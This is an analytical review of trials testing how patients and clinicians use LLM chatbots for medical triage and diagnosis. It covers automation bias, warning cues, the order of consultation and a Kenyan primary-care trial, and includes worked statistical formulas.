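An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* called it somewhat misleading to compare the results of the models working alone with those of users, because people with expertise had probably written the models' queries. The models did receive complete scenarios written by doctors, so the 94.9% figure applies to ideal descriptions. Better-informed users could narrow the gap, but the trial doesn't show by how much.

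The age of the models is a bigger limitation. On their own, the three models chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, so a participant who described everything perfectly and followed the advice would still often have been wrong. Yamin and colleagues found that newer models catch nearly all the emergencies in the ChatGPT Health vignettes, so users could benefit more from them. But nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with current models.

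AI summaries in search results were still uncommon when the Oxford team collected its data. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, note that Google has since introduced them in over 100 countries. Advice to use a search engine instead may now send people to another language model's answer, so a guide should name a specific website.

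### Other trials with patients and the public

One German trial suggests that complete descriptions would not have been enough. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each of 600 adults one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then read advice from ChatGPT or the symptom-checking app Ada and chose again.

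The share of correct choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada, a symptom checker, but went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT. The researchers entered the symptoms themselves and showed participants only the results, so incomplete messages from participants can't explain why ChatGPT didn't help. They chose Ada because it had done well in earlier tests, so other symptom checkers may help less.

The models of that period may not have been accurate enough to help much. According to the systematic review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, language models alone chose the right level of care in 58% to 76% of cases, compared with 47% to 62% for laypeople. The layout of the answers could also be part of the problem. Some of the 24 people whom Kopka and colleagues interviewed felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. *CARE-Bench* (2026)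 describes a reply to "I feel dizzy" that mixes self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, which makes it hard to see what to do now.

Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (NCT07250516) was much larger than the Oxford trial and used newer models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Its registry entry records 6,360 participants between April and July 2025. Each read one of 48 vignettes, suggested up to three causes and chose a level of care. They then used either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. The trial has nearly five times as many cases as the Oxford one, and the first answers show what people would have done without help.

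The registry entry doesn't include results, and they will be harder to interpret for two reasons. The university registered the trial more than four months after it ended, so the entry isn't evidence that the researchers chose their outcomes before seeing the data. They also excluded search engine users who finished in under three minutes and DeepSeek users who finished in under six. If the higher cutoff removed more careless participants from the DeepSeek group, the chatbot would look better than it was.

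Two other studies involved people with real medical appointments. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran a month-long experiment at a Chinese hospital that covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits. They offered a random half of certain doctors' patients free access to a chatbot before the visit. Only 17% of those patients used it, but the offer still lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. It raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. If the offer affected only the patients who used the chatbot, the fall in prescriptions among them was about 27 points:

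4.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 27

The chatbot's advice showed the same pattern. It added warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of being sued. They may be right, but warning people about antibiotics is also sensible where doctors overprescribe them.

Patients with access also reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow the doctor's advice, although some survey estimates were imprecise. It isn't clear whether they ended up healthier. Guidance to consult a chatbot before an appointment could therefore change patients' treatment as well as how well they prepare.

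The other study is Google's trial of guided conversations, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, which analyzed data from 802 people. Among those who answered the survey, 73.8% felt prepared after a guided conversation, compared with 57.0% after using the basic chatbot. Clinicians rated 67.2% of the guided conversations as comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the basic chatbot conversations.

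However, the clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the participants' ratings, so people who felt well prepared had not necessarily had a better conversation. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. In a commentary on a different trial of a chatbot for patients referred to specialists, Basu (2026) writes that evidence from live care remains scarce.

### Trials of advice on using a chatbot

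At least two trials have randomly assigned members of the public to receive advice about chatbots. In the second study of *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, 300 adults asked one of three chatbots about screening for breast or prostate cancer. Half of them first saw a one-line tip, the OARS rule, which reminded them to find out their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely these were.

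The tip improved the answers, but they remained poor. Without it, the answers earned only about 17% of the possible points on one scale for health information and 13% on another. The tip accounted for roughly 5% and 4% of the variation in scores. People's messages grew only slightly, from an average of 7.3 words to 8.2. The trial used models available in 2024, including GPT-3.5.

Ayre and colleagues tested whether they could teach people which questions not to ask ChatGPT. They recruited Australian ChatGPT users without a university education and analyzed the answers of 592 people. One group watched a nearly four-minute animation, another looked at seven images with the same messages, and a control group saw an infographic about healthy eating. Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT lower-risk questions about general knowledge, such as what gout is, and higher-risk questions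 seeking personal advice, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom.

| Average score | Animation | Images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1–5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Knowledge about ChatGPT (0–5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The most encouraging result is that people became more cautious only about the higher-risk questions. A general warning might have put them off the lower-risk ones too. But they reported their intentions immediately after the lesson and may not act on them when worried at night. The trial also can't show that avoiding the higher-risk questions leads to better decisions. The researchers based their messages on what ChatGPT could do in 2023 and 2024. If a current chatbot would recognize an emergency that its user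 would ignore, the lesson could do harm by discouraging the user from asking.

### Instructions the failures suggest

Each failure in the conversations suggests an instruction, but none of these instructions appears to have had a direct test with the public.

| What went wrong | Instruction it suggests | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People left out important symptoms | "Say where it hurts, how bad it is and how suddenly it started. Then ask what else the chatbot needs to know." | Google's guided chatbot asked for context itself, and its users felt better prepared. |
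| People chose badly among the suggestions | "Ask which possibility is the most dangerous, and what you should do first." | The OARS rule slightly improved answers about screening, but nobody measured decisions. |
| Closed questions narrowed the answer | "Ask what could be causing this, not whether it's stress." | In model tests, a friend's reassuring opinion changed some borderline recommendations. |
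| Similar messages got opposite advice | "If you get two different answers, follow the more urgent one." | No trial with people. It would probably cause more unnecessary visits. |
| People trusted a confident tone | "Ignore how sure the chatbot sounds." | The Australian animation lowered trust in general, but didn't test this advice. |
| Chatbots gave in to users who played down symptoms | "If it tells you to get emergency help, don't try to talk it out of it." | Simulated users only. |

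The first instruction is close to the SMART guide's advice to give context, but it also includes asking the chatbot what is missing. People may be willing to say more if asked good questions. In an experiment described in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people who unknowingly chatted with dermatologists posing as a chatbot sent more messages and answered more questions than people who talked to a language model.

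Testing such an instruction online would be cheap. Suppose 43% of people choose the right level of care without it, as in the Oxford trial, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. They would need about 800 people in each group, with one scenario per person. The Oxford team paid participants £2.25 each, so 1,600 people would cost £3,600 at that rate.

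## Trials with clinicians on when to trust the model

Three common instructions for clinicians are to get trained, stay skeptical, and form their own view before consulting the model. Randomized trials offer some evidence on each, though nearly all used vignettes instead of patients.

Much of this research responds to a disappointing result in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 50 American physicians worked through up to six difficult cases, and a random half could use GPT-4 alongside their normal resources. Graders who didn't know each physician's group scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

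The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 percentage points. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and the result doesn't hold for every task. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that in a later trial with 92 physicians, GPT-4 raised scores on decisions about managing patients by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case. Goh and colleagues suggested that training in prompting might help physicians get more from a model, but didn't test this.

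### Does training help?

A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi in Lahore, Pakistan, gave physicians 20 hours of training before its trials. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians completed the study. Those who could use GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources.

Every participant in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, so the trial measured the effect of access to the model, and training may not explain the contrast with the American trial. The physicians there also started from a much lower score, which left more room for improvement, and they used a newer model. To test training, researchers would have to give everyone the model and train only a random half.

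Even with training, the physicians scored 11.5 points lower than GPT-4o did alone. But they beat it in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, Qazi's university. Qazi said the model seemed to have missed warning signs and context in those cases.

The team's next trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how trained physicians respond to bad advice. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases. They had taken a course on what models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. For each case, they could choose whether to look at a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unmodified for 22 physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other 22.

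The preprint reports these results:

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top-choice diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on the other three. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice.

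The trial shows that physicians with 20 hours of training can still be misled by bad advice. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. The comparison group had ChatGPT's real recommendations for every case, so some of the drop came from losing good help rather than from being misled. In the team's earlier trial, access to GPT-4o raised scores by 27.5 points. Comparing separate trials is imprecise, but losing that help could explain much of a 28-point drop.

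Experience doesn't fully protect clinicians from wrong suggestions either. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions didn't come from a language model, and errors in practice may be rarer or less obvious.

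### Warnings and traffic lights

The simplest way to encourage skepticism is a standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested this in a randomized trial and concluded that such warnings fail (*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*). One likely reason is that the notice is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help a doctor find the wrong ones.

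Knowing that advice came from an AI may not help much either. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who wrote all the advice themselves but labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whichever label it had.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as one possible remedy for automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) combined this idea with a warning specific to each case. They randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to two groups and gave both groups six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

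One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues:

- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to set realistic expectations.
- A numerical rating of the particular recommendation and a traffic light, both calculated from the average rating of three language models.

According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, red meant that the three models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy. Orange meant that the average was higher but below 100%, and green meant that all three models had 100% confidence.

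Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that a warning can help clinicians who use a language model, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The physicians saw both cues together, so the result can't show whether the accuracy figure added anything to the effect of the traffic light.

The traffic light may also work less well outside the trial. People had planted the errors, and these may be easier for a model to detect than mistakes made by models. One of the three rating models was GPT-5.1, which was therefore checking advice from its own product. The other two came from different companies, but Wind and colleagues found that three models sometimes all choose the same wrong answer to a radiology question. If all three raters made the same mistake, the light could be green for dangerous advice.

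A hospital could build this kind of signal into its software, whereas an individual doctor could at best ask a second model. The signal also helps only if clinicians act on it, and those in a Kenyan trial ignored some valid alerts.

### Forming your own view first

Making people decide before they see the advice is a form of "cognitive forcing", arranging a task so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. It may reduce over-reliance but takes more effort, according to the research summarized in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026).

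In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 American clinicians to consult a customized version of GPT-4 either before or after forming their own view. In both groups, the model could then show where it and the clinician agreed or disagreed, criticize each diagnosis and discuss the case.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
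| Clinicians who formed their own view first | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the model's view first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Clinicians did better with the model in either order than with conventional resources. However, the 75% figure comes from the answers that the own-view-first group gave before seeing the model's. Some of that group's improvement may therefore come from considering the case a second time, which could help even without a model.

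The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6). For the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the model's view first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). So the trial doesn't support the claim that forming your own view first leads to better decisions. But the model was usually right, which favors whichever order makes people accept its advice more often. Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors to test which order better protects against them.

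Clinicians who consulted the model second improved their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after seeing its answer, but lowered them in 12, or 8% of the total. Their procedure was also harder to follow. Six of the 43 clinicians in this group departed from the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers, while everyone in the other group followed them.

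The most useful finding for guidance is that the model's diagnoses matched the clinician's more often when it had seen the clinician's view. Clinicians who formed their own view first pasted it into the system along with the case, and the system's instructions told the model to analyze the case independently before considering that view. To check whether it did, Everett and colleagues compared 29 of its answers from each group with the clinicians' initial answers. All three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of cases when it had seen the clinician's view, and in 3% when it hadn't.

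The researchers did this analysis after the trial, and it covers only two of the six cases. But the difference is too large to dismiss, and it means a doctor may mistake the model's repetition of their own diagnosis for a second opinion. A better instruction would be "Write down your diagnosis first, but give the model only the facts until it has answered." Everett and colleagues didn't test this combination, but it takes little effort and keeps the doctor's and the model's views independent.

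Having doctors answer on their own first doesn't guarantee that they will stick to their answer after seeing a model's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. The physicians answered alone, then saw a model's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own.

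Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians had been wrong and the model was right, they switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time, so they abandoned about one in three correct answers. What they did depended heavily on whether they thought the sources supported the model:

| | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support it |
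|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's right answer after being wrong | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own right answer when the model was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row contains only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't randomly vary the quality of the sources. Still, these physicians formed their own view and read the sources, as many guides recommend, yet gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a passage seemed to back the model. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that makes the answer correct. It is therefore better to advise doctors to check that a source proves the answer than to advise them only to check the sources, though they may find this hard to do.

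### When skepticism pays off

Simple arithmetic shows why the same instruction can help with one model and do harm with another. Let *p* be the probability that the model's advice is right. Users accept right advice at rate *a* and wrong advice at rate *b*. When they reject advice, they rely on their own judgment, which is right with probability *h*.

If the model is right, a user who accepts the advice is right, and a user who rejects it is still right with probability *h*. Accuracy in these cases is *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*. If the model is wrong, only a user who rejects the advice can be right, so accuracy is (1 − *b*)*h*. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives

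accuracy = *p*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*h*

Suppose that *h* is 0.7, so users get 70% of cases right on their own. For a trusting user and a model that is right 90% of the time, the calculation is

0.9 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.7) + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 ≈ 0.90

The table compares this trusting user with a skeptical user and a selective user. The selective user accepts right advice as often as the trusting user does, and wrong advice as rarely as the skeptical user does.

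| | Trusting | Skeptical | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice (*a*) | 95% | 70% | 95% |
| Accepts wrong advice (*b*) | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy when the model is right 90% of the time | 90% | 86% | 93% |
| Accuracy when the model is right 60% of the time | 65% | 71% | 76% |

The trusting user does better than the skeptical user with the good model and worse with the poor one. The two users are equally accurate when the model is right about 79% of the time. With the poor model, the trusting user would do better without any advice, and the skeptical user gains only one point from it.

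Becoming more skeptical improves accuracy when

(1 − *p*) × *h* × (fall in *b*) > *p* × (1 − *h*) × (fall in *a*)

The left side is the share of all cases in which rejecting wrong advice avoids an error, and the right side is the share in which rejecting right advice causes one. Skepticism is therefore most useful to people who are good at the task themselves. If *h* is only 0.4, the trusting user makes fewer errors once the model is right more than about 52% of the time. This matters because doctors often use OpenEvidence for questions outside their own specialty, where their unaided judgment is probably weaker.

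The formula also shows a problem with trials that plant errors in half the cases. With *p* at 0.5, the skeptical user is about 10 points more accurate than the trusting one. So a nudge that made physicians suspicious of all the model's advice could produce a gain like the 7.6 points in the traffic-light trial, but reduce accuracy in a clinic where the model is right 90% of the time. The traffic light was meant to make physicians selective and may have done so, but researchers can't confirm that from the overall score. They would need to compare the groups separately on cases with right advice and cases with wrong advice.

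### Hard cases are hard for both

The formula assumes that *h* is the same whether or not the model is right. The results from Chanda and colleagues can test this, because the physicians first answered every question alone. They did worse on the questions the model got wrong, where they were right in 48 of 92 decisions (52%), compared with 473 of 644 (73%) where the model was right.

This makes rejecting wrong advice less valuable, since the user's own answer may also be wrong. If *h* were 71% in all cases, the formula would predict that 46% of these physicians' final answers were right when the advice was wrong. The actual figure was 34%. In the earlier example, using the two separate values of *h* lowers the break-even point between trusting and skeptical users from 79% to about 76%. Assuming a single value therefore makes general skepticism look somewhat better than it is, but it hardly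 changes the conclusion in this example.

Mistakes that doctors and models share can also make automation bias look worse than it is. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions only in a randomly chosen subset.

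When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' leading diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. The difference is 17 points, so counting every match as blind trust would overestimate the effect of the advice roughly threefold. Even that difference could be due to chance, as the odds ratio was 2.08 with an interval from 0.89 to 5.19. Showing the suggestions also raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. But the comparison group had no reference materials, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would be in practice.

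### What "be skeptical" can and cannot achieve

Telling people to be skeptical can protect them from a model that is often wrong about the kind of question they are asking, if they can answer it reasonably well themselves. But it doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong. If they respond by rejecting more of the model's answers, right and wrong alike, the instruction will do more harm as models improve. With a model that is right 97% of the time, the skeptical user in the example would be right in 90% of cases and the trusting user in 96%.

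Some people question whether doctors should check the model's answers at all. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people working with AI. Goh and colleagues and Qazi's team found the same pattern in their trials. This can happen under the formula because someone who accepts every answer is right as often as the model. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the skeptical user's checking lowers accuracy by four percentage points.

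But these trials gave the model complete vignettes, and even then the Pakistani physicians did better than the model in nearly a third of cases. Accuracy scores also weight every error equally, so checking the model's answers can still be worthwhile if it catches the most dangerous errors.

A better aim is to lower *b* without lowering *a*, and changing how a model presents its advice may help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with images. Three randomly assigned groups got GPT-4's advice in different formats, and a control group got none. Step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis raised accuracy by 12.2 points over the control group (5.3 to 19.2). A ranked list of five possible diagnoses raised it by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

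The formats differed most when the model's diagnosis was wrong. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the model's wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of these cases. Those who saw the list gave its top choice in 63.3% of cases when the explanation was correct and 80.0% when the explanation was also wrong. When the model's diagnosis was right, agreement was high with either format. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning therefore came close to what guidance should aim for, which is following the model only when it is right.

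The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format and was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. It is sensible to tell clinicians to ask the model for its reasoning and look for the step that doesn't fit their patient, but that instruction needs its own trial.

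Doctors may also treat advice differently when the patient is real. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier trained to distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it did little better than chance. This suggests that the physicians weren't copying wholesale, but it doesn't show what they would have done if the chatbot had been wrong.

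## A trial in working clinics

Vignettes can't show whether a model's advice makes patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers preferred the notes clinicians wrote with the tool, but treatment failed about as often with it as without it.

### How the tool and the trial worked

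Penda Health, the company that runs the clinics, relies mainly on clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Its tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic patient record. Each time an officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the tool sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o without the patient's name. It then shows green for no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one. Officers get this advice without asking for it and are free to reject it.

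The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to have access to the tool and 51 to work without it. They randomized officers instead of patients because an officer who learned something from the tool might apply it to the next patient. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analyzed 9,347 of them.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians independently judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew whether the officer had used the tool.

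### Why the adjustment reversed the direction

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer didn't. These counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly against the tool. The main analysis, which adjusted for clinic and officer, gave 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), in favor of the tool.

This kind of reversal can happen when the two groups saw their patients in different clinics. The following numbers are invented:

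| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where failures are common | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic where failures are rare | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 40 of 3,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but its overall failure rate looks worse because most of its patients came from the clinic with more failures. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

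The Kenyan groups were unbalanced in this way. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the patients in the tool group but 8.6% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic treated 1.9% of the tool group and 13% of the others. This probably explains the reversal, although the paper's tables don't give the failure rate at each clinic, which would confirm it.

The adjustment for officers works differently, because each officer belonged to only one group. The statistical model allows for some officers having more failures than others for reasons unrelated to the tool, so one busy officer with unusually many failures has less effect on the adjusted estimate than on a simple count.

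The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is imprecise. Agweyu and colleagues estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The range includes zero, so the trial doesn't prove a benefit. However, the team designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

The estimates favored the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average. The researchers also couldn't reach 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other. These missing patients matter somewhat because the whole comparison depends on 196 failures.

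### Better notes, similar treatment

Physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, officers had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). The University of Birmingham, one of the universities involved, used this kind of finding instead of the main outcome in the headline of its press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

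Antibiotic prescribing didn't clearly change. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Antimalarial prescribing and the diagnosis of high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition didn't clearly change either. Some of these comparisons included too few patients to be very informative. Only 59 patients received an antimalarial, and the interval for incorrect use runs from 0.17 to 3.43.

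Officers with the tool classified fewer adults as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%). The team suggests that they had already recognized established diabetes in some of these patients. Spending on antibiotics was also about 15 cents lower per patient, while using the model cost only 4 cents per patient. But the researchers did this analysis after the trial, and the 4 cents doesn't include the cost of building or maintaining the system.

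The notes may have improved without any change in care, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record and make their reasoning look more complete. The reviewers also rated notes about every kind of illness, while the prescribing results covered only a few conditions, so treatment may have improved for conditions the researchers didn't measure.

An experiment at two Nigerian clinics tested how much it matters whether the reviewer has met the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues had health workers write a care plan, read a model's feedback and revise the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

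The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans. The share was only 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. For 59 selected patients, academic doctors also rated the plans from the written records. In their ratings, the share of plans with errors fell by 15.8 points after the feedback, compared with 3.6 points in the ratings of the physicians who had examined the same patients.

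The academic doctors may have been right, since they had more training and the disagreement seems to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, where poor treatment does its damage years later. But the physicians may have known which patients were unlikely to keep up a more aggressive treatment. Until somebody settles this, a better-rated note is weak evidence of better care. The health workers' opinion that the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits is even weaker evidence.

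### What officers did with the red alerts

In the Kenyan trial, physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs that came with red alerts. They rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

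Ignoring good advice can't have been the officers' main problem. Reviewers judged 716 decisions unjustified, but officers rejected the advice entirely in only 232 cases, so they had followed at least some of it in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions. In most of these, they had probably followed only part of the advice, for example by ordering a recommended test but keeping an unnecessary drug.

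Abaluck and colleagues also report that the health workers in Nigeria followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

These results suggest an instruction such as "For each red alert, deal with every point or write down why you disagree." This instruction is untested and would take time to follow. Some officers also had good reasons that the reviewers couldn't see in the written record, such as which drugs were in stock or what the patient would agree to. Written reasons would at least let a clinic find out how often such unrecorded knowledge explains the disagreement.

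### What rated errors can support

An earlier study of nearly the same tool produced a more impressive result by using a different measure. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics, where the company had given the tool to a random half of the officers in each clinic. Independent physicians rated 5,666 of the records. During the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

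Officers with the tool made about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. The later trial's best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. The two results are compatible if only about one in 15 treatment errors leads to a failure within two weeks. That is plausible. The physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, but only 4.3% of patients seen by officers without it said they weren't feeling better eight days later. Many of the errors, such as an unnecessary antibiotic or missing advice, have little effect on a cold that gets better anyway.

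| Outcome | Result with the tool | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Rated errors (2025 study) | 13% fewer treatment errors | The recorded care came closer to what reviewers consider good practice |
| Not feeling better (2025 study) | 3.8%, against 4.3% without it | Very little, since about 60% of patients gave no answer |
| Treatment failure (2026 trial) | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | A large short-term effect on health is unlikely |
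| Prescriptions (2026 trial) | No clear change | Whether patients received different drugs, for a few conditions |
| Death or hospital admission (2026 trial) | 14 patients, against 17 without it | Almost nothing about rare harms |

Error ratings also depend on the rater. When two physicians judged the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement doesn't favor either group, but a rated error is often one physician's opinion. OpenAI funded the 2025 study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial, and OpenAI's only role was to give Penda computing credits and technical help.

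Patients' behavior can mislead in the opposite direction. Korom and colleagues found that patients given inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate medication (12.3%). Some may have been pleased to get an antibiotic. A tool that stops unnecessary prescriptions could therefore lead more people to return to a clinic, which might count against it in a trial that measures return visits.

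Differences in how Penda introduced the tool may also have mattered. In the first month of the 2025 study, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches and showed each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, but stayed at about 40% among officers who couldn't see the alerts. Penda had also made the software faster, so coaching may not explain the whole drop. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool.

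The trial began four days after the earlier study ended. If some officers in the trial's control group had just spent weeks using the tool, they may have kept the habits they learned, which would make the two groups more alike.

In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the tool's last rating of the treatment was red and in 34% of those where it was green. The colors were informative, but a clinic should tell its staff that green doesn't mean the plan is correct.

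### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, which is about the improvement that the adjusted odds ratio suggests. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of patients in each group:

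*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.020 and *p*₂ = 0.015, this gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 10,800

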